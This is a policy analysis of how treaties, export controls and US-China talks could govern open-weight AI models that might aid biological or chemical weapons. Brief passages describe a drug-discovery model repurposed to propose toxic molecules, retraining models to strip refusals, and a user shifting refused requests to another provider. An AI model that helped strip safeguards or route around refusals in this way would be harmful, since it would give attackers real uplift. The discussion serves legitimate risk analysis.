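The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons very broadly. Any toxic chemical or precursor counts as one unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as farming, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and amount fit that purpose. Because the definition doesn't depend on a list, it covers even a new poison proposed by an AI model.

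The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the chemical weapons treaty, describes a well-known experiment in which researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model and it generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic. The molecules were only computer predictions, so there was no chemical for the treaty to ban. The treaty does ban developing chemical weapons, and someone who did the same design work in order to hurt people might already be breaking that ban. That would make the user a criminal, but the model's weights would still not be a toxic chemical.

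The Chemical Weapons Convention is therefore better suited to cross-border misuse than the Biological Weapons Convention, although chemical weapons do not spread from person to person.

### Resolution 1540

Resolution 1540 deals directly with individuals and groups, and it binds every UN member, including those that have not joined the two treaties. States must not support non-state actors who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must have effective laws against such attempts and against assisting them. They must also control "related materials", which include technology that someone could use to design or produce the weapons.

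A model that gives uplift fits the ordinary meaning of that phrase, which is the best argument that B must control the model's release. However, the resolution limits the definition to technology that is covered by a relevant treaty or multilateral arrangement, or is on a national control list. The main arrangement is the Australia Group, which also controls technology for making its listed items but, like American export law, exempts information in the public domain. B could argue that published weights are in the public domain.

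If B has not put any model on its own control list either, the duty to control related materials hardly applies, because it covers only what B or its partners have already decided to control. The resolution does not specify whose national list counts, so A could argue that its own does. Few governments would accept that reading, since it would let any state extend every other state's export controls.

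The duty to have laws against assisting non-state actors does not depend on a list. But it has the same problem as the CWC, because B can have such a law and still conclude that a company that publishes a model for the public isn't assisting anyone in particular.

### What B's government knew

Under all three texts, A's case is stronger if B's officials knew that the model was dangerous. They might know because the developer sent them its test results, as signatories of the EU's code of practice must. This gives governments a bad incentive not to ask for tests, because they can then plead ignorance more easily.

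The standard from the genocide case limits this excuse because it covers what a state should have known. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly treated some of their models as possibly dangerous since 2025. A government would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the same risk from an open-weight model that matched those models in biology.

A would also have to show that this model made a difference. B could reply that the attacker would have got the same help from another model, perhaps one published in A. The BioTIER refusal tests support that reply, at least for written help, because one permissive model answered nearly all the hazardous requests.

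B could also cite Article X of the BWC and Article XI of the CWC, which commit members to the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes, and present an open model as an example of that exchange. Neither article permits help with weapons, but both make it harder to argue that members agreed in 1972 or 1993 to restrict a general source of knowledge.

The most defensible reading of the treaty texts alone is that B may not knowingly let a company publish a model made for weapons work and must act on a clear warning. Beyond that, B has wide discretion. No government appears to have formally accused another of breaking either treaty by allowing a model's release.

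### Members and enforcement

The BWC has 189 parties, according to Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*.

| | BWC | CWC | Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States bound | 189 | 193 | Every UN member |
| Signed but never ratified | Egypt, Haiti, Somalia, Syria | Israel | – |
| Never signed or joined | Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea, Israel | Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan | – |
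| Who checks compliance | Nobody; a small support unit collects members' voluntary reports | OPCW inspectors | A Security Council committee reviews states' reports |
| Where a state can complain | A meeting of members, or the Security Council | The OPCW, which can send inspectors at short notice | The Security Council |

The United States, China, Britain, Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and all the EU countries belong to both treaties. The leading open-weight developers are therefore already in states that have accepted these duties, and signing up the remaining non-members would not make those duties any clearer. (States that stay outside an agreement raise a separate problem.)

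The OPCW enforces the chemical weapons treaty. Its inspectors watched members destroy all their declared chemical weapons stockpiles, a task completed in 2023. The inspectors also visit factories that handle certain chemicals. OPCW investigators found that Syria had used chemical weapons after joining the treaty, and in 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights.

This system has limits even for chemical weapons. No member has ever used its right to demand a short-notice inspection of another. In March, the UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supported "restoring 241 industry inspections", the usual number for a year. According to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026), the United States has since halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Inspectors check chemicals and chemical plants, so they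 would have nothing to inspect at a company that trains models on rented computers.

Under the BWC, A could ask for a meeting of members or complain to the Security Council. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, can each veto any action there. In 2022, Russia used both procedures to pursue allegations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. The meeting ended without agreement, and the Security Council then voted down a Russian proposal for an investigation, with only Russia and China in favour. The outcome shows how much would depend on politics, but it doesn't prove that a well-founded complaint would fail, because most governments regarded Russia's allegations as disinformation.

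### Why biological inspection is hard

Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, compares the Biological Weapons Convention to a gentleman's agreement. Inspectors cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a hidden weapons programme because both use the same equipment and processes, and some experts now think true verification may be impossible. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, notes that governments once considered restricting breweries because their equipment could also produce biological weapons.

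Inspectors can check a chemical factory by weighing its stocks and comparing them with its records. This works less well for biological agents, because a laboratory can quickly destroy a living agent and later regrow it from a tiny sample. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had far greater powers in Iraq than any treaty would give them, yet Iraq did not admit until 1995 that it had produced biological weapons.

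Chemical evidence can mislead too. In 1998 the United States bombed a medicine factory in Sudan after satellite images and a soil sample seemed to show weapons work. The American allegation concerned an ingredient of a nerve agent, a chemical weapon, although Lewis cites the case as a warning about biological verification. It is a better warning about acting on remote evidence in general, and it supports having inspectors who can go inside.

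Governments spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system for the BWC. They disagreed about how far inspectors could go at a site, and about export controls, which some developing countries saw as a way for rich ones to withhold technology. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks ended because they required consensus. American officials argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheat but could expose biodefence work and companies' secrets.

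The American objection had some merit, since a government could keep weapons work away from the sites it declared. But visits could have made cheating riskier and more expensive even if they missed some cases. The Soviet Union, for example, ran Biopreparat while it was a member of the BWC and never had to let in a treaty inspector. Fluegel reports that discussions about verification have largely stagnated since 2001.

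### The American proposal of September 2025

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades. Russia called the idea "brilliant", and Fluegel urged other members to use the political opportunity even if they doubted the technology.

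The United States did little to develop the proposal, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a first-hand account by someone with 29 years' experience of BWC meetings. Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and the White House published no plan. When members met in Geneva that December, the American delegation did not submit a paper, but it held a lunchtime event on the 15th with officials from four departments.

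Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, suggested using AI to help countries fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains, investigate outbreaks and improve DNA screening. He said AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures", and mentioned verification again only at the end, without connecting it to AI. An activist asked how anyone could prepare such a system for the job and maintain confidence in it. According to The Trench, the officials avoided the question.

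Some of DiNanno's suggestions would be useful. Software could compare a country's reports with its scientific publications and purchases, and pick out discrepancies for a person to examine. Fluegel found both enthusiasm and strong scepticism among BWC experts, but none who thought AI could fill the gap alone. AI could help an inspectorate decide where to look, but the BWC doesn't have one.

Better pattern-finding also does not reveal intent. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* observes that the use of a biological tool is almost no evidence of the user's purpose. Even Anthropic, which could read scientists' exchanges with Claude, did not know whether the scientists meant to make a weapon. A verification system would usually have less information than Anthropic did.

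Trump's proposed system would have checked whether states were making weapons, but nothing in the proposal covered checking whether a state had let a company publish a dangerous AI model.

### The BWC working group

Since 2022 a working group has been trying to agree on ways to strengthen the BWC. A draft of its report proposed a new group to develop verification measures, possibly including legally binding ones, but the working group failed to finish in December 2025. The annual meeting of members that was supposed to act on the report lasted one day because Russia blocked the agenda.

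NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the next-to-last session of the talks, in August 2026. Delegates made progress on a science and technology mechanism that would report to members every year. The mechanism is the part of the talks most relevant to AI because the BWC has no permanent body that could examine questions such as how much AI models help people develop biological weapons. Such a body could make it harder for a government to claim it had no warning, though it could not order anyone to withhold a model.

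Delegates remained divided over transfer controls. Some prioritized access to materials, technology and expertise for peaceful purposes, while others defended each state's right to refuse transfers that could contribute to a weapon. A and B would have a similar disagreement about an open-weight model. After August, only five days of negotiation remained, in a final session due to open on 7 December. The group reports to a review conference in 2027, which could also agree to read Article III as covering help to individuals.

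### The OPCW and AI

The OPCW has gone further. Its head set up a temporary group of 15 experts from 14 countries, who worked throughout 2025 and held one of their three main meetings in Shanghai. Their March 2026 report makes 16 recommendations. Many concern the organisation's own use of AI, for example to process members' declarations, identify chemicals and train inspectors, while others concern misuse.

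The advisers want the OPCW to keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning how to make chemicals, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check. OPCW staff would warn these companies about the risks and encourage them to take precautions. The OPCW report mentions checking users' identities, blocking attempts to design banned chemicals, and testing models for dangerous abilities before release.

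The advisers also propose a list of warning signs to help national authorities recognise misuse. It could include unusual patterns of questions, anonymous access for sensitive requests, and purchases of toxic chemicals without a good reason. If someone used a downloaded model, the authorities could detect only the purchases.

Remote laboratories let a customer order an experiment over the internet without buying the ingredients or touching the equipment. The advisers warn that monitoring purchases may then show only part of what is happening, and that authorities will depend more on the laboratories' own records and customer checks.

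Another recommendation is to use AI to search for new routes to known chemical weapons, particularly those that avoid controlled chemicals. This could show governments which chemicals to add to their lists before an attacker finds these routes. But the findings would be dangerous, so the OPCW would have to guard them as carefully as it wants companies to guard their tools.

The advisers' 16 recommendations are not binding, and none would have states test or license models before publication. The OPCW can try to persuade a developer in B to add safeguards, but only B's government could legally require them.

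## How much protection is lost if some states stay outside?

If B's government refuses to require safeguards, other governments can still agree on them among themselves. Suppose nine of the ten countries with capable AI developers do so and B stays out. The nine may get most of the protection they wanted if they are controlling goods such as DNA or chemicals, but almost none if they are controlling models that anyone can download.

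### Sums and weakest links

Economists treat this as a problem of public goods, benefits that reach everyone whether or not they helped to pay for them. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had usually assumed that the contributions simply add up. That is true of climate change, where a tonne of carbon dioxide counts the same wherever it comes from. Under what Hirshleifer called the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides. If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the efforts of *n* countries, the two rules are

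sum: protection = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ

weakest link: protection = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

Under the first rule, a country that tries harder always adds protection, but under the second it does so only if it was the country doing the least.

The economist Scott Barrett applied these rules to international problems in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). He classed defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, because a pathogen released in one country threatens all the others. Each country gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit from its own prevention and cannot count on its neighbours' efforts. Barrett therefore expected governments to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

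Hirshleifer showed that the weakest-link rule gives people a stronger reason to contribute, because anyone who shirks spoils the result for themselves too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found less free riding under the weakest-link rule than under the others.

Smallpox eradication worked this way. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, according to Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*. If health workers had failed to contain it, the disease would have survived. Once smallpox was gone, every country could stop vaccinating, including the last to get rid of it.

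Restricting AI models is different, because the last country to join may lose by joining. If nine of ten countries stop their developers from publishing strong models, everyone who wants one has to get it from the tenth. Barrett describes a similar situation with technical standards, where a country may profit from differing from the others because it faces less competition. The encouraging results from the experiments therefore probably don't apply to a government that sees open models as a way to win users.

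### Nine states out of ten

How much protection is lost depends heavily on what the states are controlling, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each of ten states has one AI developer and a tenth of the world's suppliers of some material that a weapon requires. The developers' models are equally capable, and any of them could help with the weapon. In the third column, the tenth state's developer is instead six months behind the others.

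| States that restrict models and materials | Downloadable model, all developers equal | Downloadable model, tenth state six months behind | Suppliers still willing to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Available at once | Available at once | 100% |
| Five | Available at once | Available at once | 50% |
| Nine | Available at once | Available after six months | 10% |
| All ten | Not available | Not available | None |

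When all the developers are equal, restricting the first nine makes almost no difference, because an attacker needs only one model. Similarly, in the BioTIER tests, five further models added little to what the most permissive one would answer.

If the tenth developer is behind, the nine states gain a delay each time models acquire a new dangerous ability. Suppose the danger from the newest models doubles every year. Models that are six months older are then about 29% less dangerous (2^−0.5 ≈ 0.71). This reduction is useful, but it does not grow over time. Six months is long enough for the nine to fix a flaw in DNA screening software but too short to build a vaccine factory. The delay disappears if the state that stays out has the leading developer. In practice, open-weight models have recently trailed hosted ones by two to ten months.

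Materials follow the additive rule more closely, so each state that joins removes another tenth of the suppliers. If nine join, suppliers in the tenth may expand to serve customers the others turn away, but buyers in the nine still have to get the materials across a border.

### Adding the other hurdles

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 30% chance of getting good enough advice, a 50% chance of obtaining the materials, a 20% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 50% chance of avoiding arrest. If these hurdles are independent, the chance of getting past all four is

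0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.5%

If an unguarded model raises the chance of getting good advice to 90%, the total triples to 4.5%. The total would triple regardless of the other three numbers, unless one of them was zero.

If nine states restrict only their models, the attacker's chance stays at 4.5%, because the tenth state's model is just as good. If they control materials instead, they might lower the chance of obtaining them from 50% to 20%, since some buyers would still find suppliers in the tenth state. The attacker's overall chance would then fall to 1.8%, nearly as low as if all ten states had kept the model from the public. Different numbers would change the comparison, but nine states can lower the risk by controlling materials even if the tenth does nothing.

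The calculation is too optimistic if the hurdles are not independent. If the model also raised the chance of success in the laboratory from 20% to 30%, the total before any controls would be 6.75% instead of 4.5%.

Attackers also differ in ability. Suppose one in five is a well-organised group that can both obtain the materials and do the laboratory work, while the rest can do neither. Each hurdle on its own would stop 80% of attackers, but everyone who gets past the first also gets past the second, so 20% get past both. If the hurdles were independent, only 4% would.

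### Which states can be the weak link?

Most states lack the means to publish a leading model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of 39 countries that host public cloud computing centres, 30 of which offer the specialised chips that AI requires. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. An agreement on releasing new models could therefore achieve a good deal with very few members, if they included the countries with the most computing power.

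*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) discusses what economists call a privileged group, whose members have enough resources and enough at stake to provide a public good even if others don't help. The United States and China might be such a group for open-weight models, because their developers publish the strongest ones. If both governments required developers to leave dangerous biology out of their models, the best unrestricted model would come from a third country and would probably be weaker. Blomquist and colleagues caution that great powers acting separately may instead race each other. They also note that because there are so few frontier developers, a handful of states make the decisions about safety.

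The number of possible weak links will probably grow. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Training costs have not fallen as much, so being able to run models cheaply doesn't make a country a leading developer. But the threshold at which a model becomes dangerous stays fixed as computing gets cheaper, so more countries will eventually be able to train a model that crosses it.

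Once a developer has published a dangerous model, almost any country, even one with no AI industry, can weaken protection elsewhere by letting a website offer copies.

For the later hurdles, the important states are those that make DNA or chemicals and those where someone could work in a laboratory unnoticed. Reviewing a book by Barrett, Anomaly (2009) highlights the idea that failed states can be weak links, which gives every country some interest in the stability of the others. A state with no AI companies could therefore matter a great deal to biological security, even if it has very little effect on the supply of models.

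### Why states stay out

Some states lack the capacity to carry out a treaty even after signing it. OPCW (2024) reported that 29 of the CWC's 193 members (15%) had no legislation to implement it at the end of July 2024, 27 years after it took effect. Another 36 (19%) had covered only some of the basic measures. A government with too few lawyers, inspectors or customs officers needs money and advice, and threatening it will do little good.

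Other countries may be slow to help states that lack legislation, even when doing so is clearly in their own interest. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, found that financing smallpox eradication was a struggle although its benefits were more than 400 times its costs. Few of the states that lack legislation are likely to train a leading AI model, so helping them would mainly protect against misuse of materials and laboratories.

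Other governments are able to comply but object to the terms. They may see safety rules as a way for rich countries to keep the best technology, as some developing countries saw export controls under the BWC. Blomquist and colleagues accept that such rules could hold back development or preserve old inequalities. Such a government might join if it had a say in the rules and got reliable access to models in return.

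Some governments stay out because they gain from it. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calls open release "an industrial strategy" in its own right. Among scientific papers that used a single family of models, it found that Chinese developers made 61% of the open-weight models chosen in 2026. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for most of that share. According to Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, and developers have built more than 200,000 other models from Qwen. A government whose companies have such a lead would lose a lot by banning them from publishing weights, but much less by only requiring them to leave out dangerous biology.

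A state with a secret weapons programme may belong to every treaty, and Paxton and Yassif, in their introduction to a collection of essays for NTI, stress that such programmes are hard to identify. An AI agreement would do little about such a state, because it can train or alter models in private. But the state has little reason to publish a model that would help its enemies, so it is less likely than an open commercial developer to release a dangerous one. The exception would be a government that passed such a model to an armed group.

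Other countries can't always tell why a government is staying out. A government that wants to protect its companies has good reason to say it objects on principle, and offering it aid or a say in the rules would not then persuade it to join.

### How other agreements treat outsiders

CWC members may not trade chemicals on the treaty's two strictest lists with countries that have not joined. For chemicals on the third list, which industry uses in large quantities, a non-member's government must certify who will use them and for what, and promise not to pass them on. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, credit these measures with encouraging countries to join. Both work for the OPCW, and they do not compare the effect of trade with other reasons for joining. The restrictions have not brought in Egypt, Israel or North Korea, which probably stay out more because of security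 than trade.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, went further. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing the first group of controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. The treaty also provided for bans on products containing the chemicals. But a non-member that met the limits and reported its data could be allowed to trade as if it had joined. From 1990, the treaty promised developing countries compensation for the extra costs of complying.

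In a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett credits both the payments and the trade restrictions with bringing in developing countries. Anomaly adds that industry had fairly cheap and effective substitutes for the chemicals, so the trade restrictions faced less resistance than they would with fossil fuels.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts pressure on countries through the banking system. It sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons, and publishes two lists of countries that fall short. Those on the "grey list" have agreed to correct their weaknesses by a deadline, and FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) does not call for extra checks on their transactions. For countries on the high-risk list, FATF (2025) asks all governments to require these checks and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures.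 Countries can get off the lists, as Algeria and Namibia did in June when FATF (2026) removed them from the grey list after inspectors had visited.

### What would work for a file?

In all three cases, outsiders need something from members, such as chemicals, customers or banking services. A developer that gives its model away can distribute it without any of these. Gomes compares open weights to the encryption software that the United States tried to keep from foreigners in the 1990s. The attempt failed because people could copy the code. Export controls have worked better on physical equipment, such as the centrifuges used to enrich uranium.

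But the developer may want foreign chips, rented computers, investors or paying customers for a hosted version, before or after it publishes a model. Members could require it to pass a biological safety test to get some of these. This would put pressure on a company with business abroad, but not on one that has its own chips and a government willing to pay its bills.

Members could also refuse products built on a model that had failed the test, as members of the Montreal Protocol did with products containing banned chemicals. For goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing any, the treaty asked members only to study whether a ban was feasible. A program written with a model's help would be similarly hard to ban, because it may contain no sign of which model the programmer used.

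The exemption for non-members that met the Montreal Protocol's limits would be easier to adapt to AI. China might not want to join an agreement led by Western governments, but its developers could still leave dangerous biology out of their models and publish the test results. Members could then treat those models like their own. FATF takes a similar approach with its lists, judging countries by what they do and setting out how they can improve their position. An AI version would need testers that both American and Chinese developers trusted, or the lists would soon look like a trade weapon.

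A narrow rule about biology might also share one of the Montreal Protocol's advantages, a cheap substitute for what it restricts. Filtering the training data in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments cost very little. If it worked as well for large models as for the small ones tested, a country could follow the rule and keep its open-weight industry while giving up almost nothing.

Threats would have to be believable too. Barrett's chapter points out that a severe punishment also hurts the countries that impose it, which makes them less likely to carry it out. If European companies and American scientists rely on Qwen, banning it would hurt them badly, and Beijing would know that. The US and European governments could easily threaten a small country with no important models, but they would gain little by it.

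### Would restriction drive use out of sight?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, objects that restricting open-weight models could make the world less safe. Most countries cannot train their own leading models. If they cannot download one either, they have to send their data to foreign companies or find a model through unofficial channels. Gomes expects more hidden use, deeper dependence on a few foreign providers, and a shift of customers to companies outside Western regulation.

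The evidence for hidden use is indirect. Gomes cites an American case against smugglers who moved at least $160 million worth of controlled chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. These examples show that people evade restrictions on technology they want, but not what happens when governments restrict open weights. An employee who uses a banned chatbot to write emails is also not much like someone planning an attack.

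The argument about visibility is also weaker for downloaded models, because their use is already out of sight. A restriction that led some users to a properly monitored hosted model would make misuse easier to notice. Gomes's objection is more convincing when a restriction cuts people off from a well-monitored hosted service, as happened when Anthropic had to switch off Fable, or when no affordable hosted service exists. Gomes says subsidised access to monitored computing would keep more activity where someone can check it.

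The argument about dependence is harder to answer. A health ministry that runs a downloaded model can keep patients' records in the country, and nobody abroad can switch the model off. But the ministry is only partly independent, because it still relies on a foreign company for the next version. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* describes scientists' move from GPT to Qwen or DeepSeek as spreading their dependence among more suppliers without ending it.

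Gomes does not oppose every restriction and accepts that limits can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities. Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce its risks. A rule limited to dangerous biology would largely fit both positions, since the health ministry could still download a capable model.

### Could exclusion make a rival more dangerous?

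Nathan Paxton, writing for NTI in September, is concerned about states rather than lone attackers. American politicians and company leaders want to keep China from sharing in their AI advances, and some of them also warn that AI could end humanity. Chinese leaders might reasonably see being excluded from such a technology as a threat, whatever reassurances they receive.

Paxton draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders tend to assume the worst about a rival's ambiguous actions and that suspicion in one field spreads to others. China might therefore suspect that the United States also wanted biological weapons and become more interested in having its own. This would be a security dilemma, in which one country takes steps to defend itself and another, feeling threatened, responds in kind.

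Paxton offers no evidence that Chinese leaders have reasoned this way. They also have strong reasons not to want such weapons, which Paxton describes as unpredictable and slow to take effect. But a small rise in the chance of a state programme could matter more than a large fall in the chance that a novice succeeds, because a state has the staff and laboratories that the novice lacks.

The strength of this objection depends on whom a control excludes. Chip bans aimed at China, and trusted-access programmes that turn away every Chinese scientist, fit Paxton's description closely. A test for biological risks that both American and Chinese developers had to pass would give Beijing much less reason to suspect a hidden purpose, especially if Chinese experts had helped to write it.

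## What could governments agree on, and could it be checked?

The most useful agreement against cross-border misuse would be a narrow one between the United States and China, requiring developers in both countries to test whether a model can help with biological weapons before publishing its weights. Other countries could check part of that promise, because anyone can examine a published model. In 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have not announced a joint rule on biology or open weights.

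### The American and Chinese talks

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Officials from the two countries had discussed it once before, in Geneva in 2024, but announced no result.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the talks for the United States. Before meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, he expected to discuss "both open and closed weight models" (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). At the meeting in New York on 20 September, he proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries'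 trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Trump and Xi approved a regular dialogue and an incident channel in Washington later that week. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to report. The governments promised to hold another exchange in November. In early October, 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, suggested three topics for it in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: a shared way to grade AI risks, detailed rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for other countries. It wanted governments to report incidents in which models escape or go out of control. It also mentioned deepfakes, but not weapons.

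On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not set a separate date for the exchange or said who would staff the channel.

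The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Trump told NBC that both wanted "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent as saying they had agreed that humans should be involved in every major military decision. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for human control of AI, with no reference to military decisions. None of these accounts mentions biological weapons or open-weight models.

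It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting was the promised exchange. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session. Five days after the summit, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), a column for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still described the dialogue as scheduled for November. Abiri recommended that the talks turn next to what developers must do before release, since an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

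### The UN, the AI summits and the red lines

The UN has created two AI bodies since 2025, both limited to non-military matters. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts that summarises the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The other is a Global Dialogue, in which governments discuss AI and the chairs write a summary. Neither can bind a country, but the panel could help governments address biological risks by giving them an account of the evidence that no single country or company controls.

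China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In July, China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

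A separate series of AI summits came closer to a rule on weapons. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons. China attended but did not sign. Ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but it produced no thresholds. The United States and Britain also refused to sign the Paris summit's general declaration. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which relies on voluntary cooperation.

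In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI scientists, called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that no country would allow, and to enforce them. With less than four weeks left, governments have no such agreement. The closest they have come is the promise about military decisions that Bessent described, which resembles a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

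Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a more modest plan to the UN Security Council in September. Governments would first agree on something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally set up a global alert system. The United States and China have started with the last step, the alerts. The ban would add little by itself, because making biological weapons is already illegal whatever tools people use. An agreement has to cover what developers in country B may publish if it is to affect what a person in country A can download.

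### Shared thresholds and tests

Suppose the United States and China each promised that no developer in its territory would publish a model that gives more than an agreed amount of help towards a biological or chemical weapon. To check a model against that limit, testers would first have to retrain it to remove its refusals, since users can do the same.

The two governments would need a more exact standard than "significant help". They could name the tests, the effort that testers must put into drawing out the model's abilities, and the score that counts as failing. They would also have to allow for chance. Suppose each government wrote its own 100 secret questions, equally difficult, and a model could answer about half of all such questions. The two scores would usually differ by no more than

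1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 14 percentage points

but a difference of ten points would be unremarkable. A model could honestly pass in Beijing and fail in Washington. With 400 questions each, the margin would fall to about 7 points. Governments could also treat a score near the line as a reason for more testing, so that neither had to accuse the other of cheating.

If a developer broke the rule, another government could download the model and find out, possibly within days. By then other people would have copies too, so the agreement would need a notice period before release, in which the developer gave both governments its test results. An American company might be more willing to give its results to the US government than to China's, so each government might have to test its own developers' models and share the scores with the other.

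Models that failed would remain hosted or be revised, and outside researchers would lose the chance to study their weights. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the greater danger was control of AI by a few companies and countries. Pakistan's foreign minister warned against using safety to deny others technology. A fixed threshold confined to weapons would address much of this concern, because developers could still publish models with strong general abilities. Testing would be a heavier burden for small developers. Governments could exempt general models well below the leading ones and pay for a short biological test of specialised tools.

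An agreement between only the United States and China would cover most of the best open-weight models. Mistral, the best-known developer outside those countries, is French and already subject to the EU's AI Act. The agreement would help only until developers elsewhere caught up.

### A common rule on training data

Governments could instead tell developers to leave an agreed set of hazardous material out of training data. In experiments with small models, this protection lasted much longer than refusals and had little downside. On paper, China would be easier to persuade than the United States, because official Chinese guidance already recommends such filtering and American federal policy does not.

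A breach would be hard to prove. A model's weights don't contain a list of the documents used to train it. Inspectors could ask to see the training data, but there may be trillions of words of it, and developers have commercial and legal reasons to keep it private, including the risk that writers would find their books in it and sue. Testers could more easily question the finished model about the excluded topics and measure how much retraining it takes to restore the knowledge. The results would still be ambiguous, because a capable model may work out facts that its developer had carefully removed from the training data.

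A precise list of the papers excluded from training data would give an attacker a reading list, so governments would probably publish only broad categories and share the details with developers privately. Fully open projects would struggle to keep those details private because they publish their training data, and anyone could compare it with the original sources to see what was missing. Developers could disguise the dangerous part by also removing a good deal of harmless biology, but that would make the model less useful to biologists.

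For these reasons, the filtering rule works better as a recommended way to pass a test than as a separate promise. Developers could use another lasting safeguard if they found one, but would fail the test if they filtered badly.

### Warnings about misuse

The incident channel could carry warnings about people as well as models. If an American provider banned a group for seeking help with a pathogen, the US government could tell the Chinese government which reseller the group had used, and Chinese providers could watch for the same customers. Warnings would make it harder for a user to take a refused request to another company, as the virology platform did with requests that Claude refused. They would interfere very little with open research, and the two countries could start alone because most of the large providers are American or Chinese.

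Each government would have to trust the other with sensitive information. Anthropic did not name the countries behind the five biological projects it disclosed. If the scientists in such a case worked for a state institution, a warning to that state would reveal to officials how the provider had caught their staff. If the scientists were innocent, the warning could expose them to punishment. The governments could limit the first warnings to those about groups that neither supports, such as suspected terrorists, and leave out the scientific content of the requests.

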